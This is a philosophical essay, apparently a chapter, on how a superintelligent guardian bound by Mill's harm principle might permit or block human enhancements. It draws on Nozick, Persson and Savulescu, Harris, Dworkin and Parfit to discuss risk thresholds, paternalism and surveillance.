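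The number of holders may still matter, because it affects the value of her work. The first thousand people with the skill might find many cures, while the billionth might add almost nothing. Suppose that a new holder's research would save 0.05 lives a year on average. That is five times the expected deaths, so a guardian that weighed lives saved equally against lives lost would allow it. A guardian with a harm aversion λ of 9 would count each expected death ten times, so it would require the research to save at least 0.1 lives a year. As more people gained the skill, each new holder would add less benefit, and either guardian would eventually stop approving new holders. Feinberg's rule can therefore support a limit on numbers without treating any applicant as guilty of what others do.

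A limit on numbers would force the guardian to choose between people with equal claims, as it had to among the persuaders. A lottery would be fair here too, but it would ignore useful information about the applicants. For example, if some agreed to work only in a supervised laboratory, their chance of causing a catastrophe might fall enough for the guardian to approve them all.

### What the guardian might owe the teacher

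Blocking the teacher to make everyone else safer places the whole burden on her. The American philosopher Robert Nozick addressed this kind of unfairness in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thought people may prohibit someone's risky conduct to protect themselves, but may then have to compensate that person for the disadvantage. His example was a man with epilepsy who is not allowed to drive. Driving is an ordinary part of other people's lives, so the people the ban protects should compensate him, perhaps by paying for taxis.

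How much this helps the teacher depends on how many other people have the biology skill. If most of her neighbours already have it and the guardian refuses only her, she is in the same position as the man who cannot drive. If nobody has it, she has lost an extraordinary opportunity but has not fallen behind anyone, so her claim is weaker.

Money would be poor compensation, because she wants a cure. The people whom the ban protects could pay an existing laboratory to work on her brother's disease, which would give her some of what she hoped for at much less risk. They would also have less reason to demand bans carelessly if they had to share the cost. On Rowe's view, if she got her upgrade and never hurt anybody, she would owe them no compensation for harm, because the risk alone would not have been a harm.

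### Losing one's sympathy

So far the teacher's character has stayed the same. But people may also want to change how much they care about others. A surgeon might ask to feel less distress while operating, or someone like Douglas's businessman might want to lose his altruism.

Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced*, take sympathy and a sense of justice to be the central moral motives. If they are right, weakening either makes deliberate harm more likely. Suppose that half of the teacher's one-in-a-billion risk comes from accidents and half from malice, and that a change to her emotions makes the risk from malice a hundred times as high. Her total risk then rises about fiftyfold, and the number of deaths she is expected to cause per year rises from 0.01 to about 0.5. If one in a hundred of the billion made the same change, the expected number of catastrophes would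 rise from one a year to about one and a half.

These multipliers are guesses, and sympathy may be a weaker restraint on mass killing than they imply. Persson and Savulescu observe that people feel strongly for someone who suffers in front of them but little for distant strangers, and not much more for a hundred victims than for one. Someone planning an epidemic would never have to see most of its victims. Perhaps nearly everybody refrains from mass killing because of a settled refusal to kill, which could survive a loss of sympathy.

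Strengthening sympathy is not automatically safe either. Persson and Savulescu report that the hormone oxytocin can increase trust and generosity, but apparently mostly towards members of a person's own group. In experiments, people who had taken it were more willing to sacrifice someone of a different race than someone of their own race to save others. Harris similarly worries about drugs that reduce bad emotions, because a racist's aversion may be hard to separate from the aversion a decent person feels towards a torturer.

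Becoming colder does not in itself wrong anyone, and without a dangerous capability it adds little to the total risk. Suppose a surgeon could kill at most three people and has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year. If becoming colder made this a hundred times as likely, the expected deaths would be 0.0003 a year, close to the figure for an ordinary driver. The same change in someone with the biology skill would be more than a thousand times as dangerous. The guardian should therefore consider the coldness and the capability together, whichever a person asks for first. It could let the surgeon dull his sympathy, or acquire the skill of a biology laboratory if it allowed anyone to, and still refuse to let him do both.

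## Blocking the enhancement or blocking the harmful act

A guardian that refused the surgeon would be stopping him long before he hurt anyone, which he might never have done. In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill accepted that governments should prevent crimes as well as punish them, but he thought they were far more likely to abuse the power to prevent. He wrote that almost any legitimate freedom could fairly be described as "increasing the facilities for some form or other of delinquency". Almost every self-enhancement fits that description, since stronger legs help a burglar get away and a better memory helps a swindler keep his stories straight.

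### Poisons, drink and the slap-drone

Mill discussed this problem using the example of poison sales. If people bought poison only to commit murder, the state could rightly ban it. But people also need poison for innocent and useful purposes, and a ban would prevent those uses too. Mill opposed even requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because that would make poison always expensive and sometimes impossible to get.

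Mill preferred to have sellers of poisons keep a register of the time of each sale, the buyer's name and address, the exact quantity and the purpose the buyer gave. If there was no prescription, the law might also require a witness. These rules would take an honest buyer a few minutes to follow, and while a poisoner could still buy arsenic, the register would leave a record that could be used to trace him.

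Mill allowed stricter limits on people who had already shown they were dangerous. If a man had once been convicted of violence while drunk, the law could make drunkenness itself an offence for him, but not for everyone else, and punish him more severely if he got drunk and hurt someone again.

These measures suit a government that usually arrives too late to prevent the harm. The register deters poisoners because it helps the police find them, and the drinker's extra penalty works only if he remembers it before he acts. In the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks's science fiction, a machine can physically stop the attack. *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994) describes a spacefaring civilisation, the Culture, which has no laws and in which vastly intelligent AIs run the ships and habitats. A murderer is offered treatment and given a "slap-drone", which follows him for the rest of his life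 to make sure he never kills again. People who are merely violent get something milder. An essay in Sci Phi Journal observes that a society with such drones would hardly need a criminal justice system, since nobody under supervision could reoffend.

As a side effect, the drone isolates the murderer. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, quotes a character in one of the novels who explains that a person with a slap-drone doesn't "get invited to too many parties", which means "social death". The murderer may deserve that, but the isolation doesn't stop him from killing. A guard that nobody else could see would protect people just as well and harm him less.

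Mill's drinker and Banks's murderer were also restricted only after they had hurt somebody. People can perhaps accept that when the weapon is a fist. In the biology case, the first offence could kill ten million people, so the guardian has to be able to stop people who have never done anything wrong.

### The God Machine

In 2012, Savulescu and Persson imagined a machine that blocks harmful acts. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu 2016) describes this God Machine as a computer that monitors every mental state of every human being. When it detects that someone is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, or has just decided to, it alters their mental state within nanoseconds. The person changes their mind or forgets the idea, and never notices the interference. The machine does not intervene in petty theft or tax evasion. Persson and Savulescu think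 that interfering with freedom is bad in itself, so only preventing something worse can justify it.

Sparrow notes in *Better Living Through Chemistry* that the machine's inventors appeal to Mill's harm principle. Their machine, however, looks for grave immorality, while the guardian looks for harm and would have to ignore a gravely immoral act that harmed nobody else. Like the guardian, the machine leaves abilities alone. It lets people be as strong, clever and well armed as they like, as long as they never decide to use those advantages for murder.

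John Harris thinks the machine would destroy something precious, the freedom to do wrong. In his earlier attack on moral enhancement, he quoted Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made human beings "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argued that someone who cannot choose evil does not choose good either, and that "there is no virtue in doing what you must".

Persson and Savulescu answer with a kind of example that the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. A woman has a mechanism in her brain that would force her to decide rightly if she were about to decide wrongly. She considers the reasons and decides rightly by herself, so the mechanism is never triggered. She could not have decided otherwise, but she reasoned just as a woman without the mechanism would have, and it is hard to see why she deserves less praise. Harris replied that she is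 like somebody in a room locked without her knowledge, who is not free to leave. Persson and Savulescu say that she still stays freely if she wants to stay and never tries the door.

Harris (2016) offers better examples in *Moral Blindness*. A man is proud of his passport and the freedom it gives him, but officials have secretly cancelled it. He never travels and never finds out. Seriously ill patients hoard painkillers so that they can end their lives if they need to, and the machine swaps the pills for sugar. The patients die naturally without reaching for the pills. Harris thinks it absurd to say that these people have lost nothing.

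Harris is right that the God Machine takes away an option, and Persson and Savulescu can still be right about praise. Whether a woman deserves credit depends on how she reached her decision, while whether she has lost an option depends on what would have happened if she had tried to use it. Persson and Savulescu admit that the God Machine goes further than law, because people can break a law. But Harris's examples are persuasive largely because people can travel or choose the time of their own death without wronging anybody. If a man keeps a poisoned umbrella to kill his brother-in-law and somebody secretly replaces the poison with water, he has lost an option too, but nobody owes it back to him. A guardian bound by the harm principle could replace the poison, but it could not interfere with the patients' pills, because they threaten nobody else.

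The other half of the answer concerns the victims. Savulescu and Persson, quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, say that any loss of freedom "would be outweighed by the fact that there are no victims" of serious crime. Harris had objected that people would no longer learn from their moral mistakes. They reply that people could still learn from petty theft, and they quote Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov, who asks why a small girl must suffer so that others can know good and evil. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, tries to read Harris's objection more carefully and finds that it still has trouble explaining why the freedom to fall should matter more than people behaving well. This problem seems to defeat the objection, at least in the case of murder.

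Frankfurt's example does not answer a different objection, which is about knowledge. *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* points out that people under the machine seem unable to give themselves or others warranted praise for abstaining from terrible acts. A man who has put aside his anger at his brother cannot tell whether he or the machine did it, so he can never be sure he deserves the credit, even if he does.

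This problem comes from how the machine works, not from its aim. Under Yudkowsky's Sysop, the man with the laser gets an error message. He knows that something stopped him, keeps his own opinion of his neighbour, and can still argue that he was right to aim at the house. Sparrow makes a related contrast between moral education, which gives people reasons they can dispute, and biological manipulation, which treats them as objects. A guardian that can block a harmful act therefore has good reason not to alter the person's will, and to tell the person what it has done.

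Sparrow's main objection is that the God Machine dominates everyone even while it does nothing. He borrows the political philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. The slave is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. This is a serious objection to any guardian, but it does not help us choose between one that blocks enhancements and one that blocks harmful acts, because both would have the same power over people.

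### The mildest means that works

Mill's remarks about poison suggest an argument that he never had reason to make. If two restrictions would prevent the same harm but one takes away more freedom, the extra coercion prevents no further harm, so the harm principle doesn't justify it. The guardian must therefore choose the milder restriction. Blocking an enhancement takes away the harmless uses of an ability along with the harmful ones. If the guardian can stop any act it chooses, it can prevent the harm without blocking the enhancement, so it should allow the enhancement and block only the harmful acts.

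Mill had to accept registers and witnesses for poison sales because no government could keep poison from murderers without also keeping it from people who needed to kill rats. The guardian can stop the poisoning itself, so it could let anyone buy arsenic. It could also let a man who gets violent when drunk go back to the pub and stop him before he hit anyone, though his family might need time to trust the guardian.

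For most upgrades, this argument is enough. A man who wants the strength to lift a car could also break down his neighbour's door, but the guardian can hold the door shut. The argument assumes, however, that the guardian can stop the harmful act and that stopping it burdens people less than a ban would, and either assumption can be wrong.

### Upgrades that put someone out of reach

Suppose an applicant wants to become as capable as the guardian, or to build defences that nothing can break. After her upgrade, the guardian could no longer stop anything she did, so if she is dangerous, it has to act beforehand.

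However, the guardian should refuse an upgrade only because of the danger to other people. Wanting to be out of the guardian's reach harms nobody, and a guardian that refused upgrades just to keep its lead would be protecting its own power. The exception should cover only upgrades that would let someone both escape the guardian and then do serious damage. It would not cover an upgrade that made a hermit's thoughts unreadable but left his physical abilities ordinary.

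Banks imagines how a civilisation might handle such people without locking them up. A would-be emperor in the Culture can have his own starship, but the branch of the Culture that deals with foreign civilisations may follow him and stop him from injuring anyone he meets. Somebody who leaves for good loses the Culture's technology, and the same branch makes sure he doesn't arrive with too great an advantage over his new neighbours. The guardian could similarly let the applicant choose between leaving its reach without the upgrade and staying within reach with it.

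The guardian need not refuse an upgrade forever. If the guardian keeps improving, an upgrade that would put someone beyond its power to stop this year may not do so in ten years. Making her wait is then milder than refusing her permanently, provided the guardian tells her how long the wait will be and intends to keep to it.

### Abilities that harm merely by being held

Some enhancements would harm others without any separate act to block. A man might want a body that can carry any virus without falling ill, but that would shed those viruses on everybody on his train. A woman might want a new sense that picks up the thoughts of anyone within ten metres and that she cannot switch off. Both would set back other people's interests, and wrong them, just by being near them.

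The retired teacher's skill, by contrast, harms nobody while she doesn't use it. If Rowe is right that risk is not itself a harm, the chance of an epidemic does not change that. A terrible ability also doesn't necessarily give its owner power over other people, since a threat to destroy a city has little force when everyone knows that the guardian would stop it.

Even in the clear cases, the guardian should look for something milder than refusal. The man could have the same resistance with a filter that keeps the viruses in, and the woman could have the same sense with a switch. A ban on the original design is justified only because the design includes a harm the applicant doesn't need. If no safer design existed, the woman could still live somewhere remote, among people who didn't mind.

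### Victims inside a computer

The next difficulty is harm to people who do not exist yet. Yudkowsky argued for the Sysop partly by pointing to what he called the "hell polis", a community whose rulers create trillions of sentient beings to torture them, behind defences no outsider can break. Even if the Earth became a refuge for people who wanted to stay as they were, he expected the Sysop to keep watch there in case someone made "a tormentable AI on their home computer".

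If such beings can suffer and have interests, they are "others" in Mill's sense, and their makers have no more right to hurt them than parents have to hurt their children. The historical baseline is a poor test of harm here because a mind that has suffered equally since its first moment is no worse off than it was before, and so counts as unharmed. By the counterfactual baseline, each further hour of torture leaves the victim worse off than if the torture had stopped, so the guardian may stop it.

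If the guardian can see what happens inside computers, it should stop torture there rather than stop people from building them. Ordinary violence leaves bruises and witnesses, but a person whose enhanced mind could run other minds might hold a million victims in his head with no outward sign. The number of potential victims also changes how much risk is acceptable. If an upgrade gave its owner room for a trillion victims, a one-in-a-billion chance that he would fill it would amount to a thousand expected victims.

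Someone might even create victims without meaning to. Yudkowsky has suggested that a sufficiently accurate model of a person would probably believe itself to be that person, and seem to itself to have experiences, for much the same reasons as the original. If he is right, the councillor in the persuasion case could harm people just by rehearsing a speech. With enough computing power, he could test it on detailed copies of his voters, frighten them in a hundred ways to find out what worked, and then delete them.

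The guardian has the same problem, since it might predict crimes by simulating the people who could commit them. To learn whether a man would kill his wife, it might have to create both of them in a simulation and watch what he does. Yudkowsky warned against assuming that an AI able to run such simulations would be clever enough to avoid running them.

Yudkowsky proposed letting people who build private worlds run whatever they liked on top of the Sysop, which would step in only when somebody tried to abuse a sentient being. A guardian could attach the same condition to any upgrade that gives a person the capacity to run other minds, and check only for victims. Nobody yet knows how to tell which computations can suffer. If the guardian didn't know either, it would have to treat the largest upgrades of this kind as it treats other grave risks, and might have to refuse some of them.

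### When watching is worse than a ban

To stop a harmful act, the guardian has to foresee it. The God Machine does so by reading everybody's mind, and many people would rather give up an enhancement than have their minds read. If mind-reading were the only way to block the act, blocking the enhancement could be the milder restriction.

Persson and Savulescu are not very worried about mental privacy. They point out that the Christian God is also supposed to know everyone's thoughts, yet nobody accuses God of violating a right to privacy, so perhaps no such right exists. This argument is weak because believers trust God to be perfectly good, and people may reveal to someone they trust completely what they would hide from everyone else. Even if there is no right to privacy, people who know that something is reading their thoughts may start to avoid some of them, and Mill would have considered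 that a serious loss.

The guardian could let each applicant choose between enhancement with an observed mind and no enhancement. If the teacher would accept observation to have her skill, a ban would be harsher on her than the observation. But she can explain what she knows to a friend, and a guardian that relied on mind-reading would have to read the friend's mind as well. With a billion such biologists, nearly everyone would know one, so even people who never asked for an upgrade would lose their privacy.

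Often, though, the guardian can watch physical activity instead of thoughts. How well this works depends on how long the harmful act takes and whether it looks different from a harmless one. Anyone who wants to start an epidemic has to obtain materials, use equipment and spend time in a laboratory, all of which the guardian can see.

Blocking the harmful act is harder in the persuasion case than in the biology case, even though the biology case is far more dangerous. The councillor needs no equipment and only a few seconds to manipulate a voter, and a manipulative sentence may sound just like an informative one. To block the act, the guardian would have to listen to every conversation he has and interrupt some of them. Limiting the strength of his upgrade, or requiring him to address the council in writing, would be less oppressive for him and for everyone he talks to.

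### A thousand false alarms for every attacker

A guardian that does not want to watch people might prefer to test them once, when they apply. Suppose a billion people apply for the biology skill and one in a million, or 1,000 people, would use it to kill. Suppose also that the test is wrong once in a thousand times, whether the applicant is dangerous or harmless.

It will catch 999 of the dangerous applicants and miss one. But it will also fail one in a thousand of the 999,999,000 harmless applicants, which is 999,999 people. The chance that someone who fails is dangerous is therefore

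999 / (999 + 999,999) ≈ 0.001

Although the test is right 99.9 per cent of the time, only about one blocked applicant in a thousand is dangerous, because there are so many harmless applicants that those blocked by mistake far outnumber the real attackers.

A second test would help if it were as accurate as the first and its errors had different causes. About 998 dangerous applicants and 1,000 harmless ones would then fail both tests, so about half of those blocked would be dangerous. But the two tests' errors would probably be related. A man who failed one test of character because of his black sense of humour might well fail the next for the same reason.

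Waiting provides better evidence. The guardian could give people the skill and test only those who later start work on a dangerous pathogen without telling anyone. If one in ten of them means to use the pathogen, the same test will be right about 991 of every 1,000 people it picks out. It is right more often because the guardian uses it only on people who have already done something suspicious, much as Mill would restrict only drinkers who had already been violent.

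False alarms do not always make it wrong to act early. Suppose the 1,000 dangerous applicants would together cause the one catastrophe a year assumed earlier, with each catastrophe killing ten million people. Over fifty years, blocking everyone who fails the first test would prevent about 500 million deaths and wrong nearly a million harmless people, if refusing them wrongs them at all. That is about 500 lives saved for each mistaken refusal, and if nothing milder worked, it would be hard to object to the policy. But if each dangerous applicant could kill only three people, the guardian would refuse more than 300 harmless people for every life it saved. A total ban would be worse in either case, since it would refuse a thousand times as many harmless people to catch one more attacker.

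The false alarms matter most for how the guardian treats the people who fail. Nearly all of them are innocent, so it should do to them only what it could fairly ask of an innocent person. It could fairly ask for an inspection or a second opinion, but not assign each of them a slap-drone, because their neighbours might take the drone as a sign of guilt.

### From a register to a ban

The guardian's options in the biology case range roughly from mild to severe. The two most severe are watching the person and refusing the enhancement. People will disagree about which of these is worse, since some would rather be watched than refused.

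| Means | What an honest holder gives up | What it does about an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Register of holders | A little privacy | Helps to find the culprit afterwards |
| Watch on materials and laboratories, with the act blocked if it begins | Privacy at work | Stops deliberate attacks and many accidents |
| Narrower skill, or work only under supervision | Some useful research | Makes dangerous work rarer and easier to see |
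| Reading the holder's mind | Private thought, for her and perhaps her friends | Reveals plans, but not accidents |
| Prohibition | The whole ability | Prevents whatever the skill would have caused |

A register is not enough by itself. It deters a poisoner who wants to inherit his uncle's house and live in it, but somebody willing to kill millions may not care whether the police find him, and the epidemic would already have started by then. The register is still useful because the guardian can use it to decide where to look. It should be private, so that holders aren't shunned like people with a slap-drone for something they have not done.

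Watching laboratories prevents much more harm. It also guards against harm by the teacher's pupils, because anyone she taught would need materials and equipment too, and the guardian would not have to follow every conversation in which she explained her work. It covers accidents as well, which the guardian cannot foresee by reading minds because nobody plans them, but can prevent by, for example, closing a door when it sees a faulty seal.

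How reliable the watch must be depends on what it guards against. The teacher imposed 0.01 expected deaths a year, compared with 0.0002 for an ordinary driver, so stopping 49 of every 50 catastrophes would make her about as safe as a driver. But with a billion holders, one catastrophe would still get through every fifty years on average and kill ten million people. Stopping 999 in every thousand would reduce that to one in a thousand years. Feinberg's sliding scale supports aiming for the stricter standard, because the harm is so grave and the extra inspections burden the holders so little.

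If the guardian's monitoring can meet that standard, the mildest-means argument favours letting the teacher have her skill. The possible epidemic was a strong reason to refuse her when the only alternative was to trust her. It is a much weaker reason if the guardian can let her look for a cure and still stop the work that would kill people.

If the upgrade also let her grow viruses inside her own body, inspecting laboratories would not be enough, and the guardian should offer her the skill without that ability. It should refuse the whole upgrade only if it could not separate the skill from that ability and could not watch her closely enough by any means she would accept.

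She might also refuse to let anyone inspect her laboratory. The guardian could then withhold the skill, because no milder measure would protect other people, and grant it if she later allowed inspections.

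## Paternalism and the protection of others

If the guardian denies the teacher the biology skill because she will not let anyone inspect her laboratory, she may complain that it is treating her like a child. The guardian can reply that it is acting only to protect other people. Whether that makes its decision non-paternalistic depends on what paternalism is, which philosophers disagree about.

### Three definitions

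Paternalism usually means overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. The American philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives a similar definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. On his account, X acts paternalistically towards Y if X interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy without Y's consent, and only because X believes that doing so will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote Y's good.

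The political philosopher Jonathan Quong puts more weight on the paternalist's opinion of the other person. Begon, in *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, quotes his definition, which says that someone acts paternalistically if he aims to benefit another person and is motivated by a negative judgement about her ability to manage the matter well herself. The judgement may concern her reasoning, her willpower or her control of her emotions. Thinking that she lacks a fact through no fault of her own doesn't count. Quong's example is refusing to lend somebody £50 for fear that he will spend it on heroin. The lender may do what he likes with his own money, but he is still treating the borrower as unable to run his own life.

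A guardian would be paternalistic in this sense if it declined to lend the law graduate a laboratory because it thought she would regret her upgrade. The harm principle would not forbid this refusal, since the principle limits power over people and she has no claim to the laboratory. Refusing any of the three requests, however, would be interference.

Seana Shiffrin's definition is the widest. As quoted in *Paternalism and Rights* (Groll 2018), it says that A acts paternalistically towards B by substituting A's judgement or agency for B's, on the grounds that A's is in some respect better. The behaviour must aim to affect B or B's "sphere of legitimate agency", and it must concern either B's interests or "matters that legitimately lie within B's control". A need not be acting for B's good. In an example that Begon reports, a park ranger stops somebody from attempting a difficult climb because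 the climber's spouse would be grief-stricken if the climber died. The ranger acts for the spouse's sake, but this still fits Shiffrin's definition because the ranger takes over a decision that belonged to the climber.

Mill would not have let the law stop the climber either. He admitted that people who damage themselves often bring grief to their families, and thought such people might deserve reproach for unkindness. But he would have the law intervene only if they broke "a distinct and assignable obligation", such as a debt or the duty to support their children. Nobody has a right to a husband or wife who takes no risks, so the spouse's grief, however terrible, is a loss but not a violation of the spouse's rights.

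The biology case is less clear on Shiffrin's definition. Suppose the guardian blocks the teacher because it doubts she can run a laboratory without an accident. It is replacing her judgement with its own because it thinks its own is better. If everything that happens in her brain is legitimately hers to control, the block is paternalistic, even though its only purpose is to prevent an epidemic. But the danger to other people may put the decision outside her authority, in which case the block is not paternalistic. Begon notes that Shiffrin does not explain what properly falls within a person's authority, so Shiffrin's definition alone cannot settle the matter.

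The seventeenth persuader has a weaker complaint. The guardian blocks him because sixteen others are already at work, and it could do so even if it thought his judgement was excellent.

According to Begon, few philosophers share Shiffrin's view of the ranger. Dworkin's definition suits the harm principle better, because Mill was asking whose good may justify the use of power. Still, Shiffrin shows how blocking someone's choice to prevent harm to others can also insult that person. A guardian that assumes without evidence that the teacher is careless wrongs her a little, even if it is right to demand inspections of everybody.

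### The unsafe bridge

Mill imagined someone about to cross a bridge that the authorities know to be unsafe, when there is no time to warn him. An official may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires and "he does not desire to fall into the river". But if the bridge is merely risky, only the walker can judge whether his reason for crossing is good enough, so the official should warn him and let him go on, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think.

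In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dworkin describes a walker at an unsafe bridge who speaks only Japanese. A bystander who cannot explain the danger may hold him back to find out whether he knows about it. If he does know, and wants to die, the bystander must let him proceed. This is *soft paternalism*, which permits interference only with choices that are not voluntary or informed enough. *Hard paternalism* also permits overriding informed and voluntary choices, and the harm principle rules it out. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* observes that interference at the bridge does not become wrong just because the walker condemns it afterwards.

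The guardian can rarely claim, as the official can, that there was no time to give a warning, because it can speak to anyone immediately. If the graduate is about to install an implant that will fail within a week, the guardian may hold her back for as long as it takes to tell her, and then it must let her go ahead if she still wants to.

Some upgrades may have effects that no unenhanced mind could grasp. The guardian would then be like the bystander who can't explain the danger, except that no interpreter could help. If it made the person who wants the upgrade wait until she understood it completely, the wait would amount to a permanent ban. But she could recognize that part of the risk is beyond her understanding and accept it anyway, as patients do every day when they agree to operations.

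Soft paternalism is also easy to apply too broadly. Begon points out that hardly any choice is fully informed, calm and carefully considered, so people who want to interfere can usually find some defect in it. They may find defects most readily in the choices of groups they already mistrust. The guardian would notice every bias in everyone's decisions. It would need to ask whether equally muddled thinking would have troubled it in a choice it approved of.

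Even a warning can override a person's judgment. Mill wanted the person being advised to remain "the final judge". The philosopher George Tsai, whose work Begon discusses, argues that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic if it pre-empts her own thinking. This matters more when the adviser is a superintelligence, which could persuade at least as well as the councillor hopes to. If it chose words that each walker could not resist, nobody would cross a risky bridge, and it could truthfully say that it had only warned them.

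A weaker form of this is possible without superintelligence. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021) describes "hypernudging", in which an AI assistant learns from a person's past behaviour and keeps rearranging her options to make the preferred one look more appealing. She remains free to choose otherwise, but the assistant has bypassed her reasoning. The guardian's warnings should be more like the label on a bottle of poison, which is the same for every buyer. Mill thought the law could require such labels without violating liberty, since the buyer "cannot wish not to know" what is in the bottle.

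### Four tests of the real reason

To judge whether an act is paternalistic, Groll suggests asking why the person is interfering. In one of his examples, Rob hides his own car keys so that his friend Fatima, whose doctors have warned her about her hearing, cannot take his car to a very loud concert. The car and keys belong to Rob, but Groll thinks he still violates one of Fatima's rights. In Groll's view, no one else may act solely or overridingly for a competent adult's own good without authorisation.

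Mill looked for the reason behind a punishment by changing part of a case and seeing whether the verdict changed. A man who squanders the money his family needs deserves punishment for failing his family, not for extravagance, because he would be just as guilty if he had put the money into the most prudent investment. George Barnwell, a murderer in an old play, killed his uncle to get money for his mistress, but the court would also have hanged him if he had wanted the money to set himself up in business.

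The same method can be applied to the guardian by leaving the enhancer's own risks in place and taking away the effects on everyone else. Mill did not propose the four tests that follow, but they extend his method:

1. Is the stated reason harm to others?
2. Would the block lapse if only the enhancer bore the cost?
3. Would it lapse if the enhancer lived where nobody else could be affected?
4. Would it lapse if others were fully protected or compensated?

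Suppose the guardian blocks all three applicants. It says that it wants to spare the candidate who would come 51st, to keep the town able to vote out a bad government, and to prevent an epidemic. If it is sincere, the tests come out like this:

| Test | Memory case | Persuasion case | Biology case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to others? | No, only a loss | Yes, once there are enough persuaders | Yes, a risk of it |
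| Lapses if only the enhancer pays? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lapses if nobody else is in reach? | Yes | Yes, but the upgrade is then useless | Yes, if nothing she makes or knows can get out |
| Lapses if others are protected or compensated? | Yes, either will do | If protected | If protected |

In the memory case, the first test gives a different result from the others. The guardian is acting for the rival and would lift the block as soon as he was safe, so the block is not paternalistic in Dworkin's sense. But the rival faced only a loss, not a harm, so the harm principle still forbids the block. The last three tests can show whom the guardian wants to protect, but not that it may do so. If it had wanted to stop the candidates from wasting their money on a race, the block would have failed the second test too, because the candidates bear that cost themselves.

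The third test is the least reliable. A persuader alone on a desert island would have no use for his upgrade, so asking about that case reveals little. An honest guardian might also keep refusing the teacher after she moved to a remote island, because she could come home or mail somebody a sample. The second test avoids this problem because it changes only who would be harmed.

The fourth test gives different answers depending on whether other people are protected from harm or compensated for it. The candidate in 51st place has no remaining complaint if he gets an equally good post elsewhere, but money cannot compensate the dead or give voters back the power to dismiss a government. It would therefore not be evidence of paternalism if the guardian kept blocking the teacher after somebody had offered to pay for any deaths. She would have good reason to suspect a motive other than protecting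 others if it kept blocking her after inspections had made her laboratory safe.

That motive need not be paternalistic either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes paternalism from *legal moralism*, the idea that the law may prohibit conduct simply because it is wrong or degrading. If the guardian stopped a hermit from removing his sense of shame, it might be worried about his happiness or just disapprove of shamelessness, and the harm principle excludes both reasons.

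The guardian could also get around the first test by choosing a different target. It might leave the graduate alone and close the clinic that installs the implant, saying that the clinic harms its customers. Dworkin calls this *impure paternalism*, and his example is a ban on cigarette manufacturing that is meant to protect smokers. The manufacturer does harm other people, but if they know the risks, they have consented. The second test, which concerns who bears the harm, should therefore group informed customers with the enhancer.

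Mill was less sure about people who profit from other people's mistakes. He held that people may advise others to do anything those others are free to do, but he hesitated over anyone who makes a living from such advice. For example, he saw considerable force in the arguments against keepers of public gambling houses, but would not "venture to decide" whether those arguments justified punishing the keeper while the gambler went free.

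### Two reasons, one of them unstated

The guardian may have both kinds of reason at once. The biology upgrade might endanger millions and also be likely to leave the teacher severely depressed. Dworkin's definition of paternalism covers only acts done solely for the person's good, and he asks in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy whether that is too strict. He also raises the case of legislators who pass a law for paternalistic reasons when other reasons would have justified it.

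If the danger to others is enough to justify a block, the guardian's concern for the teacher doesn't undermine that justification. The people she endangers have the same claim to protection whatever else the guardian cares about. A problem arises when the danger to others is not enough and the guardian counts her own welfare to make up the difference. Suppose the guardian blocks any upgrade that imposes more than 0.0002 expected deaths a year on other people, the figure used earlier for an ordinary driver. A racing cyclist wants faster reflexes, which will tempt him to ride faster. They would add 0.0001 expected deaths a year among other people and 0.0003 for himself. The total is twice the limit, but the risk to others is only half the limit, so the guardian has to let him have the upgrade. If it blocked the upgrade "to save lives", that would be true but misleading, because most of the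 risk it prevented would be to the cyclist himself.

A hidden reason can also affect which restriction the guardian chooses. Inspections might be enough to make the teacher's laboratory safe, but the guardian might refuse her outright because that would also spare her the depression. The danger to others justifies the inspections, and any restriction beyond them is paternalistic.

Mill disliked this kind of pretence. If society was going to punish adults for neglecting themselves, he would "rather it were for their own sake" than on the pretext of preserving benefits to society that it claimed no right to demand. A person who hears the true reason can at least argue with it. If the guardian talks only about epidemics, the teacher will keep offering inspections and never learn why they make no difference.

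Comparing two of the guardian's decisions can show that its stated reason is a pretext. If two upgrades are equally dangerous to others and the guardian blocks only the one that would make its owner miserable, it is probably trying to protect the owner. This comparison requires a record of many decisions, which a single applicant would not have.

### A future self as another person

All the tests assume a clear line between oneself and others, which Parfit (1984) questions in *Reasons and Persons*. He argues that a person's identity over time consists in continuities of mind and body, which can be stronger or weaker. On this view, someone's distant future self may have so little in common with her that great imprudence begins to look like a wrong done to another person.

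Radical upgrades make the idea more pressing. Suppose a man of 25 wants an enhancement that will make him a brilliant composer for ten years and then leave him in constant pain. By 60 he will remember almost nothing of his youth and no longer care about music. If the man of 60 is practically a stranger, the young man would be making a stranger suffer so that he can have ten good years, and the harm principle appears to let the guardian stop him.

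The philosopher Michael Cholbi holds that how wrong a paternalistic act is depends on the rational powers it interferes with. *Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers* argues that some interventions his account ranks as especially wrong are less wrong than it implies when they prevent a choice that would have harmed a future self. Its premise is that some choices harm future selves in ways that would be wrong if done to others.

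One reply is that the argument requires the later man to be a different person from the composer, and on any ordinary view he is the same person, with the same name, debts and criminal record. If so, stopping the upgrade for his sake is plain paternalism. A follower of Parfit will answer that being the same person comes in degrees. But then the case for interfering also comes in degrees, and the guardian would need some way to decide how different the later man must be from the composer before it may stop the upgrade to protect him.

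The rule could also forbid every choice, because refusing an upgrade shapes a future self just as accepting it does. Without the enhancement, the composer might become a bitter clerk of 60 who desperately wishes he had had those ten years. If the guardian must protect future selves, it has to protect the clerk from the refusal and the invalid from the upgrade, and it cannot do both. It could compare how badly each of them would fare, but it would then be deciding for the young man which life is better, which the harm principle was supposed to prevent.

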